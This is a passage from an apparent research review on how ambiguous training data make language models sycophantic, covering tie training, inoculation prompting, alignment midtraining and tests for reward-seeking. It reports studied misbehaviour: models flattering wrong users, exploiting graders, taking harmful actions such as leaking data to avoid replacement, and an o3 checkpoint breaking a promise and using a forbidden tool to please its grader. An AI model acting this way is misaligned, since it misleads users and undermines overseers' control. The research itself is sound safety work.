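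This seems to contradict Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, who expected unlimited data to remove the errors in their reward models, but the word "generally" is consistent with both results. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and respond only to qualities the reward model can measure, then in the same approximation the two effects cancel exactly and the spurious feature ends with no weight. The effects may not cancel if the reward model measures quality imperfectly. Pleasing wording then gives extra information about which answer raters will choose, as agreement did in the audit example with a few wrong truth labels, and it remains useful for prediction even with unlimited data.

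The researchers tested ties on a language model by training Llama 3.2 1B to recommend hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details, such as lobby size, correlated with quality in the training data.

| Irrelevant details in the test | Correct choices after ordinary DPO | Correct choices with ties added |
|---|---|---|
| Go with quality, as in training | 92% | 92% |
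| Unrelated to quality | 74% | 83% |
| Go against quality | 64% | 87% |

In a separate test with a small neural network, accuracy on examples with reversed correlations stayed near 25% no matter how much ordinary data the researchers added. It rose to about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the data.

The theory gives a rough idea of how many ties are needed. Let α be the share of ordinary pairs, λ the variance of the spurious differences in those pairs, and σ² their variance in the ties. If these variances are the same for every spurious feature and the features vary independently, ties shrink the spurious weights to at most αλ/(αλ + (1 − α)σ²) of their former size. When a quarter of the pairs are ties and σ² equals λ, the bound is 75%. When σ² is five times λ, the bound falls to 38%. Ties therefore help most when the two answers differ sharply in style.

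Some ties are also more useful for training than others, because training on a tie changes nothing if the model already gives both answers the same score. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore first train a model on the ordinary pairs and then choose the ties on which its two scores differ most. In their version of the hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy when the correlations were reversed, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In another task, which used emojis as the irrelevant feature, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

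*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a variant that counters the existing bias by labelling the less favoured style as the winner of every tie. Weighting these pairs correctly makes the average difference in style zero at the start of training. But in the two-weight model, always choosing the plainer of two equally sound answers would eventually make b negative, as other one-sided pairs can.

Every form of tie training depends on recognising real ties. Suppose raters call praise for the kiosk and a frank warning equally good. The random labels then require a = b. Combined with the good plans, this gives (1, 1), so criticism wins only half the time. In a discussion under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, one commenter imagined a judge who can see only what looks good after careful checking. The respondent agreed that ties from such a judge can't train a model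 beyond that standard, though they can reduce the weight on what looks good at a glance. Moya and colleagues have so far tested ties only on controlled tasks where they knew which features were irrelevant, so the effect on sycophancy in real preference data is unknown.

### Side effects that readers do not foresee

Anyone who reads the GCD dataset can notice that its users are always right. Azarbal and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher could inspect it and predict the problem fairly confidently. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) looked for datasets without such obvious warning signs.

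The researchers chose eight target behaviours, including resisting shutdown, acting distressed and answering as if living in the nineteenth century. An automated search looked for small datasets, each of about 150 prompts with answers, that would train a model into one of these behaviours. In one version of the search, a language model repeatedly edited the description of a dataset, and the researchers kept descriptions that looked ordinary, revealed little about the target behaviour and led to datasets that produced it. Other versions rewrote or filtered existing data. The search produced 9,119 candidate datasets, and 6,575 passed a check by a different judge. One contains everyday questions that have nothing to do with distress, but a model trained on it answers criticism with repeated apologies.

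Twenty-one machine-learning researchers then tried to predict the effects. Each read eight datasets and picked one of the eight behaviours for each. In 63% of cases, they picked a behaviour that the dataset did produce. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most of the datasets produce several of the behaviours. In 21% of cases, they picked the behaviour that the search had targeted, against 12.5% by chance.

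A frontier language model, GPT-5.6, scored 86% on the same datasets and named the target 57% of the time. Its lead over the human researchers is less impressive than it looks, because when it missed the target, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", a behavior that 67% of the datasets in the study produced. Someone who gave that answer every time would have scored about 67%, slightly more than the human researchers.

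The search used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models tested, the largest of which had 14 billion. Only 53% of the effects that were hardest for auditing models to predict transferred to all five. Many effects are modest, and some disappear when the researchers repeat the training.

None of the eight behaviours is sycophancy. The researchers searched for these datasets, so the number they found doesn't show how often ordinary data have such effects. The study shows that reading a dataset is a weak safeguard. The OLMo 3 preference data are an unplanned case. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) adds evidence that the source of answers can itself affect what a model learns. It compares DPO on answers from a single pair of models and from a varied pool, keeping the prompts and the difference in quality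 the same. The two versions differed by about 27% in how accurately the policy learned to tell chosen from rejected answers, which suggests that the single pair supplied signals beyond the intended preference.

### From small models to frontier training

The GCD experiment shows that sycophancy can grow without sycophantic examples, biased raters or any reward for approval. Because the researchers wrote the data, they could rule out those causes, which nobody can do for a released model. Africa and Mani extended the result to larger models. But they left out runs in which the first stage failed to produce the intended fault, so their results don't show how reliably the GCD data cause sycophancy.

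The experiment is less informative about where the tendency came from. Gemma was already an instruction-tuned assistant, and in Irpan and colleagues' test Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's wrong answer only 49% of the time before any consistency training. The arithmetic data may have strengthened a habit the model already had. The same examples might have taught an initially less sycophantic model to confirm only correct answers. Repeating the experiment on models that differ in their initial sycophancy would help distinguish these possibilities.

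The size of the effect is even harder to extrapolate to frontier training. In the GCD data, every user who proposes an answer is right. Frontier developers train on many kinds of data, some of which will show an assistant correcting mistakes. Those examples may reduce the problem, but the capital-city result suggests they might not help on topics far from the ones they cover. Larger models may also generalise corrections more widely. Azarbal and colleagues tested models of 2 and 8 billion parameters, so their results can't settle this.

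Frontier developers do run into unintended side effects. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a dataset of business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Anthropic discovered this only after releasing the model, and used the finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8. It is unclear whether the cause was the kind of ambiguity in these experiments.

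## Experiments that change what the examples are taken to mean

The remedies for ambiguous data described so far add examples, penalties or new targets. Developers can also keep every answer but change the text that comes with or before it, so that training on the same answers teaches the model something different.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to each training prompt that asks for the behaviour the developer wants to avoid, then omits the instruction after training. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) applied this to the GCD data by adding sentences such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct." while keeping the assistant's enthusiastic confirmations. A model that follows the instruction will confirm the answer anyway, so training puts less pressure on it to develop a general habit of confirming.

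Two parameters are enough to illustrate how this could work. Suppose a model confirms a proposed answer with probability σ(d + k), where d is its default tendency to confirm and k is the effect of a sentence the developer adds to the prompt. On each training example, gradient descent raises d and k equally, in proportion to the probability of not confirming. Suppose the model confirms 30% of the time by default, and training stops when it confirms 99% of the time with the sentence present. The developer then removes the sentence, leaving only d.

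| Sentence in the training prompts | Confirms with the sentence, before training | Confirms without the sentence, after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 99% |
| Irrelevant | 30% | 87% |
| Asks for confirmation | 95% | 49% |
| Asks for it more effectively | 99% | 30% |

The more strongly a sentence elicits confirmation before training, the less training has to change. Some of the habit also becomes tied to an irrelevant sentence because that sentence is always present. The model does not account for whether the user is right, and in a real network d and k may change at different rates.

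A member of the project gives a similar account in a discussion of *Inoculation prompting*. The team first thought the method worked by making the rewarded behaviour consistent with the instructions. The member now thinks the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training does not strengthen the bad behaviour.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, show that the method can be selective. They trained a model on replies that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish," the model learned to write in capitals but still replied in English.

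Wichers and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to predict the sentiment of restaurant reviews, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores and the rest had low ones. The model did badly on reviews with the reverse pattern. With the best wording, telling it during training to score reviews higher if they mentioned ambiance recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions about a different concept, such as food or shoe size, did much worse, so the developer has to know or guess which feature is confounded with sentiment.

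### Which instructions work

Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on the GCD data with instructions in the prompts that said the user was correct or told the model to act as if he were. Most of these instructions made the model confirm fewer wrong answers, both on GCD problems and on other tasks. Accuracy on GCD problems usually fell slightly, while accuracy on remainders rose. For comparison, they left the training prompts unchanged and warned the model at test time that the user might be wrong. The best of seven such warnings reduced sycophancy only a little.

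The method was sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct." worked, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly left agreement unchanged or increased it. An instruction seems to reduce the behaviour it names, and praising a user evidently differs from agreeing with him.

Tan and colleagues found similar sensitivity to wording when they used inoculation against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. The instruction "You are malicious." prevented almost all of the misalignment, while "You are evil." had much less effect.

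Training a model on every candidate wording would be expensive. Wichers and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how strongly each wording elicits the unwanted behaviour before training. They compared this with how well the wording worked as an inoculation:

| Unwanted behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Confirming wrong answers (Gemma) | 0.57 |
| Hard-coding answers to tests (Mixtral) | 0.57 |
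| Writing toxic replies on Reddit | 0.69 |
| Relying on mentions of ambiance | 0.90 |

A correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation. In the GCD experiment, three instructions elicited a lot of sycophancy but did not inoculate well. However, every instruction that failed to raise sycophancy before training also failed as an inoculation, so the test is better at ruling out bad wordings than at finding the best one.

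The test failed altogether in a fifth case, a Qwen 2 base model trained on hard-coded solutions. None of the instructions elicited any hard-coding before training, probably because the base model had not learned to follow instructions. They still reduced hard-coding after training, much more than unrelated instructions did. The two-number model can't explain this if d and k always change at the same rate, because a sentence with no initial effect should then work no better than an irrelevant one. Perhaps a network links a behaviour to a description of it more quickly than to an unrelated sentence.

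Real datasets mix good and bad examples, so developers will also attach these instructions to examples that don't need them. Wichers and colleagues found that this didn't significantly reduce performance on the tasks the models were trained on, though in the Reddit experiment it made the model worse at following instructions in general.

### Whether less agreement means more correction

A model can stop agreeing with a mistaken user without giving the right answer. In *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, researchers rebuilt the GCD task to prevent shortcuts and counted how often the model genuinely corrected the user. They tried 16 instructions, each in two positions, with four random seeds.

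Placing the instruction after the user's message worked best, reducing agreement by 20.9 percentage points on average and by as much as 55.3 points for one instruction. But genuine corrections made up less than 0.6% of replies in every condition. More often, the model refused the task, gave no usable answer, avoided a clear commitment, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's answer or reasoning. An evasive reply might harm the kiosk owner less than praise, but it would not tell him that the beach closes every summer.

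*Inoculate or reflect* describes a more encouraging result on the GCD task. A strong inoculation instruction reduced sycophancy to 5.19%. When users were right, the model objected in 14.7% of cases, only slightly more than the 13.2% measured before this training. Training the model on written reflections instead of corrected answers reduced sycophancy further, to 1.78%, but made the model dispute correct users 54.3% of the time. Inoculation avoided the overcorrection seen in several earlier experiments. However, the 5.19% measures agreement with wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often the model gave the right one.

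The effect also depends on the model. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) ran a version of the arithmetic experiment on three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. Training did not make Gemma 4 31B sycophantic, so there was nothing to inoculate against. Qwen3.6 27B confirmed 29.8% of wrong answers after ordinary training and 17.7% after inoculation with some clean examples mixed in. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the figures were 14.9% and 14.7%.

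### Behaviour hidden behind the instruction

If training ties a behaviour to an instruction, a user may be able to bring it back by typing the instruction. In one experiment, Africa and Holmes trained Qwen on reckless advice about extreme sports, using an English inoculation instruction. When they later typed that instruction or a similar one, 32% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. *Inoculate or reflect* also reports that prompting at test time easily brought sycophancy back.

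Africa and Holmes tried to prevent this by replacing the instruction with an invented word that users can't type. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary and trained only its numerical representation, using about a thousand pairs of answers in which one answer had the unwanted trait and the other didn't. They then fine-tuned the model with the new token as its system prompt in the bad examples, and deleted the token before using the model.

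In the sports experiment, typing the English instruction now produced misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. When the researchers put the token back, the reckless behaviour returned, so training had only hidden it. The method also worked against exploiting an evaluation metric, but it failed on arithmetic, where the models agreed with mistaken users even without the trigger. Qwen still confirmed 27.4% of wrong answers, and OLMo confirmed 18.1%, more than after ordinary training.

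The content of the instruction may also matter less than it seems. Africa and Holmes cite work that attributes part of the effect to training under any fixed prompt, as in the second row of the two-number example. Removing a sentence that was present throughout training can weaken whatever the model learned, including what the developer wanted it to learn. Rewording the instruction in thousands of ways can restore the wanted behaviour, but often restores some of the unwanted behaviour too.

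The content of the instruction does make some difference. On the GCD data, unrelated instructions such as "Answer in English." worked poorly. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* finds that instructions that elicit a bad trait reduce emergent misalignment more than placebo prompts do. Strong instructions lowered it from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Some of the protection remained even when the instruction was present at test time, which is hard to explain if the model had merely learned to misbehave whenever it saw a particular sentence.

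### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

The experiments so far used fixed answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training and can discover ways to score well with the grader, so an instruction that asks for bad behaviour may also help it find such behaviour.

Results with inoculation are mixed. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks with inoculation exploited the grader in 23–45% of cases, depending on the system prompt at test time, and the rates varied widely between runs. Without any protection, the rate reached 49.8% under the system prompt used in training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two Qwen models exploited a loophole almost every time during training, but hardly ever after the researchers removed the inoculation instruction.

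*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) includes a medical conversation task that is the closest of these tests to learning from approval, because it partly rewards sycophancy. The paper compares inoculation with penalties on answers that exploit the reward. In Africa and Holmes's summary, inoculation gave only partial protection.

Mallen points out in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that Anthropic found general instructions effective in reinforcement learning, while Wichers and colleagues needed specific ones when training on fixed answers. This is probably because a model in reinforcement learning writes its own answers with the instruction in its prompt, so any exploit it finds is something it already does under that instruction. A fixed answer that the model didn't write may show behaviour that a vague instruction would never have elicited.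 According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has used inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Two explanations of the same cheese preferences

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) explained the intended behaviour to a model before fine-tuning it on examples. They generated many documents discussing a model spec, which is a developer's description of how its model should behave, and the reasons behind the spec. They trained the model on these documents during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

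The researchers' simplest experiment used preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One spec explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other by a liking for American things. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on documents about one spec, then fine-tuned both on the same chats about cheese. The model trained on the affordability spec came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions.

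The cheese chats are ambiguous training data because they fit more than one set of values, and neither model saw an example during fine-tuning that would tell those values apart. Both models trained on the same chats, so the difference between them had to come from the documents. As a control, Li and colleagues trained other models on the documents and on general instructions, but not on the cheese chats. These models showed the intended values less often than models trained on both the documents and the chats. The results are averages over four random seeds.

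The control leaves open whether the documents changed what the model learned from the chats, or whether each simply contributed something of its own. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, recreated the experiment as closely as they could on six models to find out. If T is a score for how strongly a model shows a value, they calculated

T(documents and chats) − T(chats only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

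A positive result means the combination does more than the documents and chats would do separately. Of twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. For Llama, the result was 0.16 for pro-America values but −0.04 for affordability. Each result came from a single training run, and Baines and colleagues didn't have all the original data and scoring code. Even so, the effect looks small and inconsistent across models.

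### From cheese to an agent facing replacement

Li and colleagues also tested midtraining on a more serious problem. A model working as a company's email agent discovered that it might be replaced and could prevent this through harmful acts such as leaking company data. The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and the fine-tuning examples were simple conversations without email or other tools.

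| Training | Harmful acts, Qwen2.5 32B | Harmful acts, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining followed by fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

On Qwen2.5, neither midtraining nor fine-tuning alone worked nearly as well as the two combined. Baines and colleagues retested the released models and found rates of 3% and 11% for the combination, so this result is better supported than the one on cheese. The two experiments used slightly different procedures. In a discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explains that the email-agent tests started from models that had already been instruction-tuned, because the team wanted to know whether the method would help production models.

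With a spec that only listed rules, Qwen2.5 twisted its own policies to justify a harmful act in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules lowered this to 12%, while explaining the values behind the rules lowered it to 2%.

Midtraining became less necessary as the number of fine-tuning examples increased. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Midtrained models reached comparable results with 10 to 60 times fewer examples, depending on the model and on whether the examples included reasoning. With the most examples, Qwen3 trained on written reasoning did about as well without midtraining. Both versions were close to zero at that point, so a harder test might still show a difference. This comparison used only one seed.

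### When a few examples contradict the documents

Baines and colleagues built a setting in which a model assigns trading ships to routes. Some models first read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. The models then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, followed the charter 90% of the time after reading about the charter, and chose profit 92% of the time after reading about profit.

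The researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13% in the first model, and the rate of choosing profit fell from 92% to 46% in the second. A few examples that distinguish the two motives can sometimes outweigh millions of words of explanation, and they can teach the wrong rule as easily as the right one.

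Midtraining gave more protection in the email-agent tests. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the spec, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful acts rose from 6% to 31% with midtraining, but reached 65% without it. At 20% contradictory examples, the midtrained model's rate rose to 67%, about what it had been before midtraining.

Asking the dispatch model about its values would not have revealed the change, because its answers showed about as much knowledge and endorsement of the charter after the 2% of contrary examples as before. Training another model by reinforcement learning instead of imitation had a similar effect. The documents raised charter-following 34 points above a control after imitation, but only 8 points after reinforcement learning without reasoning. In runs with reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheaper crew.

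The tasks are fictional, and most conditions were run only once. But raters can easily prefer praise for a bad plan in 2% of the examples in a preference dataset. If they do, documents explaining that the assistant praises only good plans might not be enough to stop it from learning to praise bad ones.

### Why other midtraining results differ

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a much weaker effect. OpenAI used three copies of a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained the first on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which fictional AIs behaved well, the second on documents in which they behaved badly, and the third on neither. It then trained all three in reasoning, coding and mathematics, including with reinforcement learning.

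On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were small. On most chat tests, copies given documents about good AIs scored about the same as copies given documents about bad AIs. Average scores did not differ significantly on tests in which the model acts as an agent. In some tests, documents about badly behaved AIs led to better behaviour.

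OpenAI's result doesn't directly contradict that of Li and colleagues. OpenAI's documents told stories about AIs in general, while Li and colleagues' documents explained the principles that a particular model was meant to follow. Li and colleagues then gave examples of the desired behaviour, and their best results needed both stages. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so there were no examples of good behaviour for the documents to explain. OpenAI's result does challenge the hope that documents alone will keep shaping a model's conduct throughout long training for other purposes. The drop that Baines and colleagues saw after reinforcement learning gives some reason to worry about the combined method too.

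Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried a method closer to Li and colleagues' on Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote a list of good traits, midtrained the model on generated documents about a Gemini that had those traits, and then fine-tuned it on chats that showed them. Fine-tuning on the chats improved results on all four safety tests, including one that pressed the model to endorse a client's delusions. Midtraining helped on most of the tests and often added to the benefit of the chats. General abilities barely changed.

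The team spent weeks without a positive result before reaching that point, and midtraining often damaged the model's abilities. Starting from a model with only pretraining seemed to help, as did documents explaining how to weigh one trait against another, but the team didn't test these choices separately. Early versions could recite the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation, much as the dispatch model endorsed a charter it no longer followed.

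The chat examples also created an ambiguity. To teach the model when to ask for clarification, the team wrote examples in which the assistant responded to an unclear question by asking what the user meant. The model then asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but together they fit "ask when the question is unclear" and "always ask" equally well.

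Many of the chats also opened by validating the user's feelings, and the team suspected that this encouraged the model to accept delusions. Removing those chats and retraining lowered the share of replies with such openings from 26% to 20%, but did not reduce how often the model confirmed a delusion. A comforting tone and agreement with false beliefs can evidently vary independently, as they did in the audits of preference data.

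*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not work as a substitute for inoculation prompts, because it did not protect models against the broader misalignment that can follow from learning to exploit a reward.

### Describing the grader

In evaluation-conditioned training, the developer tells the model how reliable the feedback is by including a label describing the grader in each training prompt. The developer later uses the model with a label for a better grader than any in training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) presents two small experiments as a proof of concept.

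In one experiment, Qwen2.5 7B had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. When the answer was wrong, saying so earned 1 point, while agreeing earned s points, where s measured how easily the simulated grader could be swayed. During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If all values in that range are equally likely, agreeing also earns 1 point on average, so a model that doesn't know s has no reason to prefer either reply. A label giving s removes the ambiguity, because correcting the user earns more than agreeing when s is below 1 and less when s is above 1.

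After training, the researchers set the label to indicate a grader who could not be swayed at all. The model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after training without labels and 47.6% with shuffled labels. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. These averages combine different outcomes, since six of the nine runs learned to use the label and three remained sycophantic.

In the other experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked for unbiased writing. It scored 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% when the articles had no labels. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented less than half of the drop.

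In both experiments, the researchers knew exactly how the feedback was biased. A developer using thumbs-up ratings would first have to estimate how easily each user is swayed, and an inaccurate label could mislead the model about what the rating means.

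## Tests of whether a model has learned to pursue approval itself

Evaluation-conditioned training deliberately teaches a model to fit its answers to a description of the grader, but a model might also learn to do this without anyone intending it. Preference data that fit "help the user" and "please the user" also fit "produce whatever the grader approves". A model following this last rule would praise the kiosk if it expected a rater who enjoys good news, and would warn the owner if it expected an accountant who checks the figures.

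### The argument from mistaken labels

A short argument suggests that training leads towards the approval rule. It has three premises:

1. The approval rule fits every label, including the mistaken ones.
2. The intended rule, "help the user", does not fit the mistaken labels.
3. Training favours the rule that fits better.

If all three hold, enough training will favour the approval rule.

Suppose that raters lack a crucial fact in 2% of comparisons, like the rater who doesn't know that the beach closes, and that they pick the worse answer 88% of the time in those cases. The intended rule gives the worse answer only a 12% chance of being picked, so its average penalty on these comparisons is about 1.5 higher than the approval rule's. Over the whole dataset, the difference averages 0.03 per comparison, which is small but 200 times the difference that ten separating cases made among 100,000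 pairs.

The usual remedy for ambiguous data is to add cases where the possible rules disagree, but such cases do not help here. Each label records what the grader approved, so the approval rule would fit every comparison if the model could predict the grader perfectly. The approval rule and the intended rule disagree only where the grader makes a mistake, and there the label supports the approval rule. Correcting the mistakes removes that support, but the corrected labels fit both rules equally well.

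Christiano, Cotra and Xu made a version of this argument in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault, and a second component, the reporter, that answers questions about what the AI knows. People train the reporter on cases where they can judge the answer. One possible reporter translates the AI's knowledge into words. Another predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever people judge correctly. If a thief fools the camera, the second reporter will answer that the diamond is safe. If the training data include a case where the camera misled the people who labeled it, only the second reporter's answer will match the label.

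Cotra described a similar ambiguity about motives in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021). In the essay's analogy, a child inherits an enormous company and has to hire an adult to run it, based on interviews and trial work. A "saint" wants to run the company well for the child, a "sycophant" wants to satisfy the child in the short term, and a "schemer" has a private agenda and behaves well to get the job. All three can do equally well in the trials. The sycophant pursues approval in general, so it would criticise a plan if the judge liked criticism. The schemer would do this too, but only while approval was useful.

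### Matching what graders approve without pursuing it

The approval rule fits every label only if the model can predict exactly what raters will approve, and in practice its predictions are imperfect. If raters make predictable mistakes in 2% of comparisons, but the model mispredicts their choice in another 3% where the intended rule, plain helpfulness, would have predicted it correctly, then the intended rule fits the labels better. Raters' random mistakes don't help the approval rule, because no rule can predict them.

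A model that has not learned to pursue approval may still have learned something other than the intended rule. It can learn to help users and memorise the exceptions, as Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models memorised raters' unusual choices. It can also learn a narrow habit, such as praising any business near a beach. Both would fit the mistaken labels without any reference to a grader.

Turner raised a more basic objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to reward, and these need not include any thought of reward. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes an example credited to Turner, in which an AI has learned something like "if there is rubbish in the middle of the view, grab it". Such an AI could reliably earn reward for tidying up without representing reward. Similarly,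 a chatbot could learn to praise business plans because raters approved of praise. If it then found out that its raters now preferred frankness, it would keep praising plans until further training changed the habit.

Even if the argument's premises hold, it shows only that a model's behaviour in training will come to match what the grader approves. That match is the purpose of training a reward model, but for a policy it matters whether the match comes from habits or from tracking the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward-seeking" for the extent to which a model has an internal representation of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scorer in a test or a monitor after release.

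Tracking a grader may also take more computation than the added reward justifies. To predict what a careful rater will approve, a model usually has to work out what a good answer is and then where the rater will go wrong. In a comment on *Physics of RL*, a blog post that models how reward-seeking could spread, one reader argues that training should not favour reward-seeking if it only relies on skills each task already requires. But modelling the grader can also take less computation than the alternative. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered preferring reporters that use less computation, but translating an AI's knowledge may take more computation as that knowledge grows more complicated, while simulating a person does not. Training also does little to discourage extra thought unless developers penalise long reasoning.

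The model's existing behaviour matters too, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies this to motives as well as actions, and *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect among the tendencies a model has when reinforcement learning begins. Shapira and colleagues' amplification theorem also supports this, because if g marks answers that involve reasoning about the grader, the factor s(1 − s) is close to zero for a model that hardly ever gives such answers.

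Turner's objection shows that a model need not represent its grader to earn reward, but some models do represent it. Højmark and colleagues recount that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it. In Claude Fable 5, pushing the internal activity away from a representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation did contribute to that reward.

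### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model behaves the same way whether it is trying to satisfy the grader or the developer. The model's written reasoning does not reliably show which, because a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down, and what it writes often does not match what it does.

Describing a grader in the prompt is also an imperfect test. In one hand-picked case, a late training version of OpenAI's o3 answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of metadata indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. But models sometimes recognise the set-up as a test, which makes their behaviour hard to interpret. When GPT-5.5 was told that the grader's and users' preferences conflicted, it took this for a test and wrote the code that users preferred. It may have done so out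 of loyalty to users, but it could equally have been trying to satisfy whoever set the test.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through training. They generated articles, memos, textbooks and other documents describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and a rival authority prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. About 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, covered each authority's preference. The documents described what each authority wanted but never showed an AI acting on it, because the model could have imitated the behavior.

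The test needs a rival authority. In early experiments with only one authority, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law required a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns only what its grader likes could conclude that users like the same things. Giving the grader and users conflicting preferences removes most of the ambiguity about whom the model is trying to please.

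*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, defines the grader gap as a difference between two rates:

grader gap = R(grader wants f, rival wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, rival wants f)

Here f is some feature of the model's output, and R is the share of outputs that have it. If a model uses single quotation marks in 80% of its programs when the grader wants them and the rival does not, and in 30% when their preferences are reversed, the grader gap is 50 percentage points. A gap of zero means the grader and the rival have equal influence, and a negative gap means the rival has more. The researchers used log-odds to average over several tasks, since a feature that is already near 0% or 100% has little room to move in percentage points.

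Most of the tests used three coding-style choices with no right answer: list comprehensions or loops, single or double quotes, and catching errors or letting the program fail. The rivals were the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European regulation, which served as a control because a model has little reason to take it into account when writing code.

### The grader gap over a training run

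The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints of o3 from a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run with no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

The gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the rival was users, leadership or European law. When neither authority was the grader, the gap between them changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that the later checkpoints had just become more responsive to authorities in general. The researchers also found that neither better absorption of the documents nor more chances to recall them during longer reasoning accounted for the increase.

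The rise was clear for short Python problems and for a task involving a broken promise, but smaller and less certain for longer programming exercises and for coding tasks that included a moral dilemma. The researchers don't know why, though the model may have recalled the documents less often on the latter two.

A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants tasks completed. The researchers then gave the model a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, although it could not finish the task without that tool. This is how often it broke the promise:

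| Checkpoint | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint sided with the grader in both cases. In one hand-picked transcript, it recalled that leadership considers any broken commitment a failure, reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, made the promise, and then used the tool anyway.

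The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so they did not make an honest model dishonest. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate of promise-breaking well below its starting point, perhaps because all of them made honesty more salient. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, also produced a small gap between the two sets of documents for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

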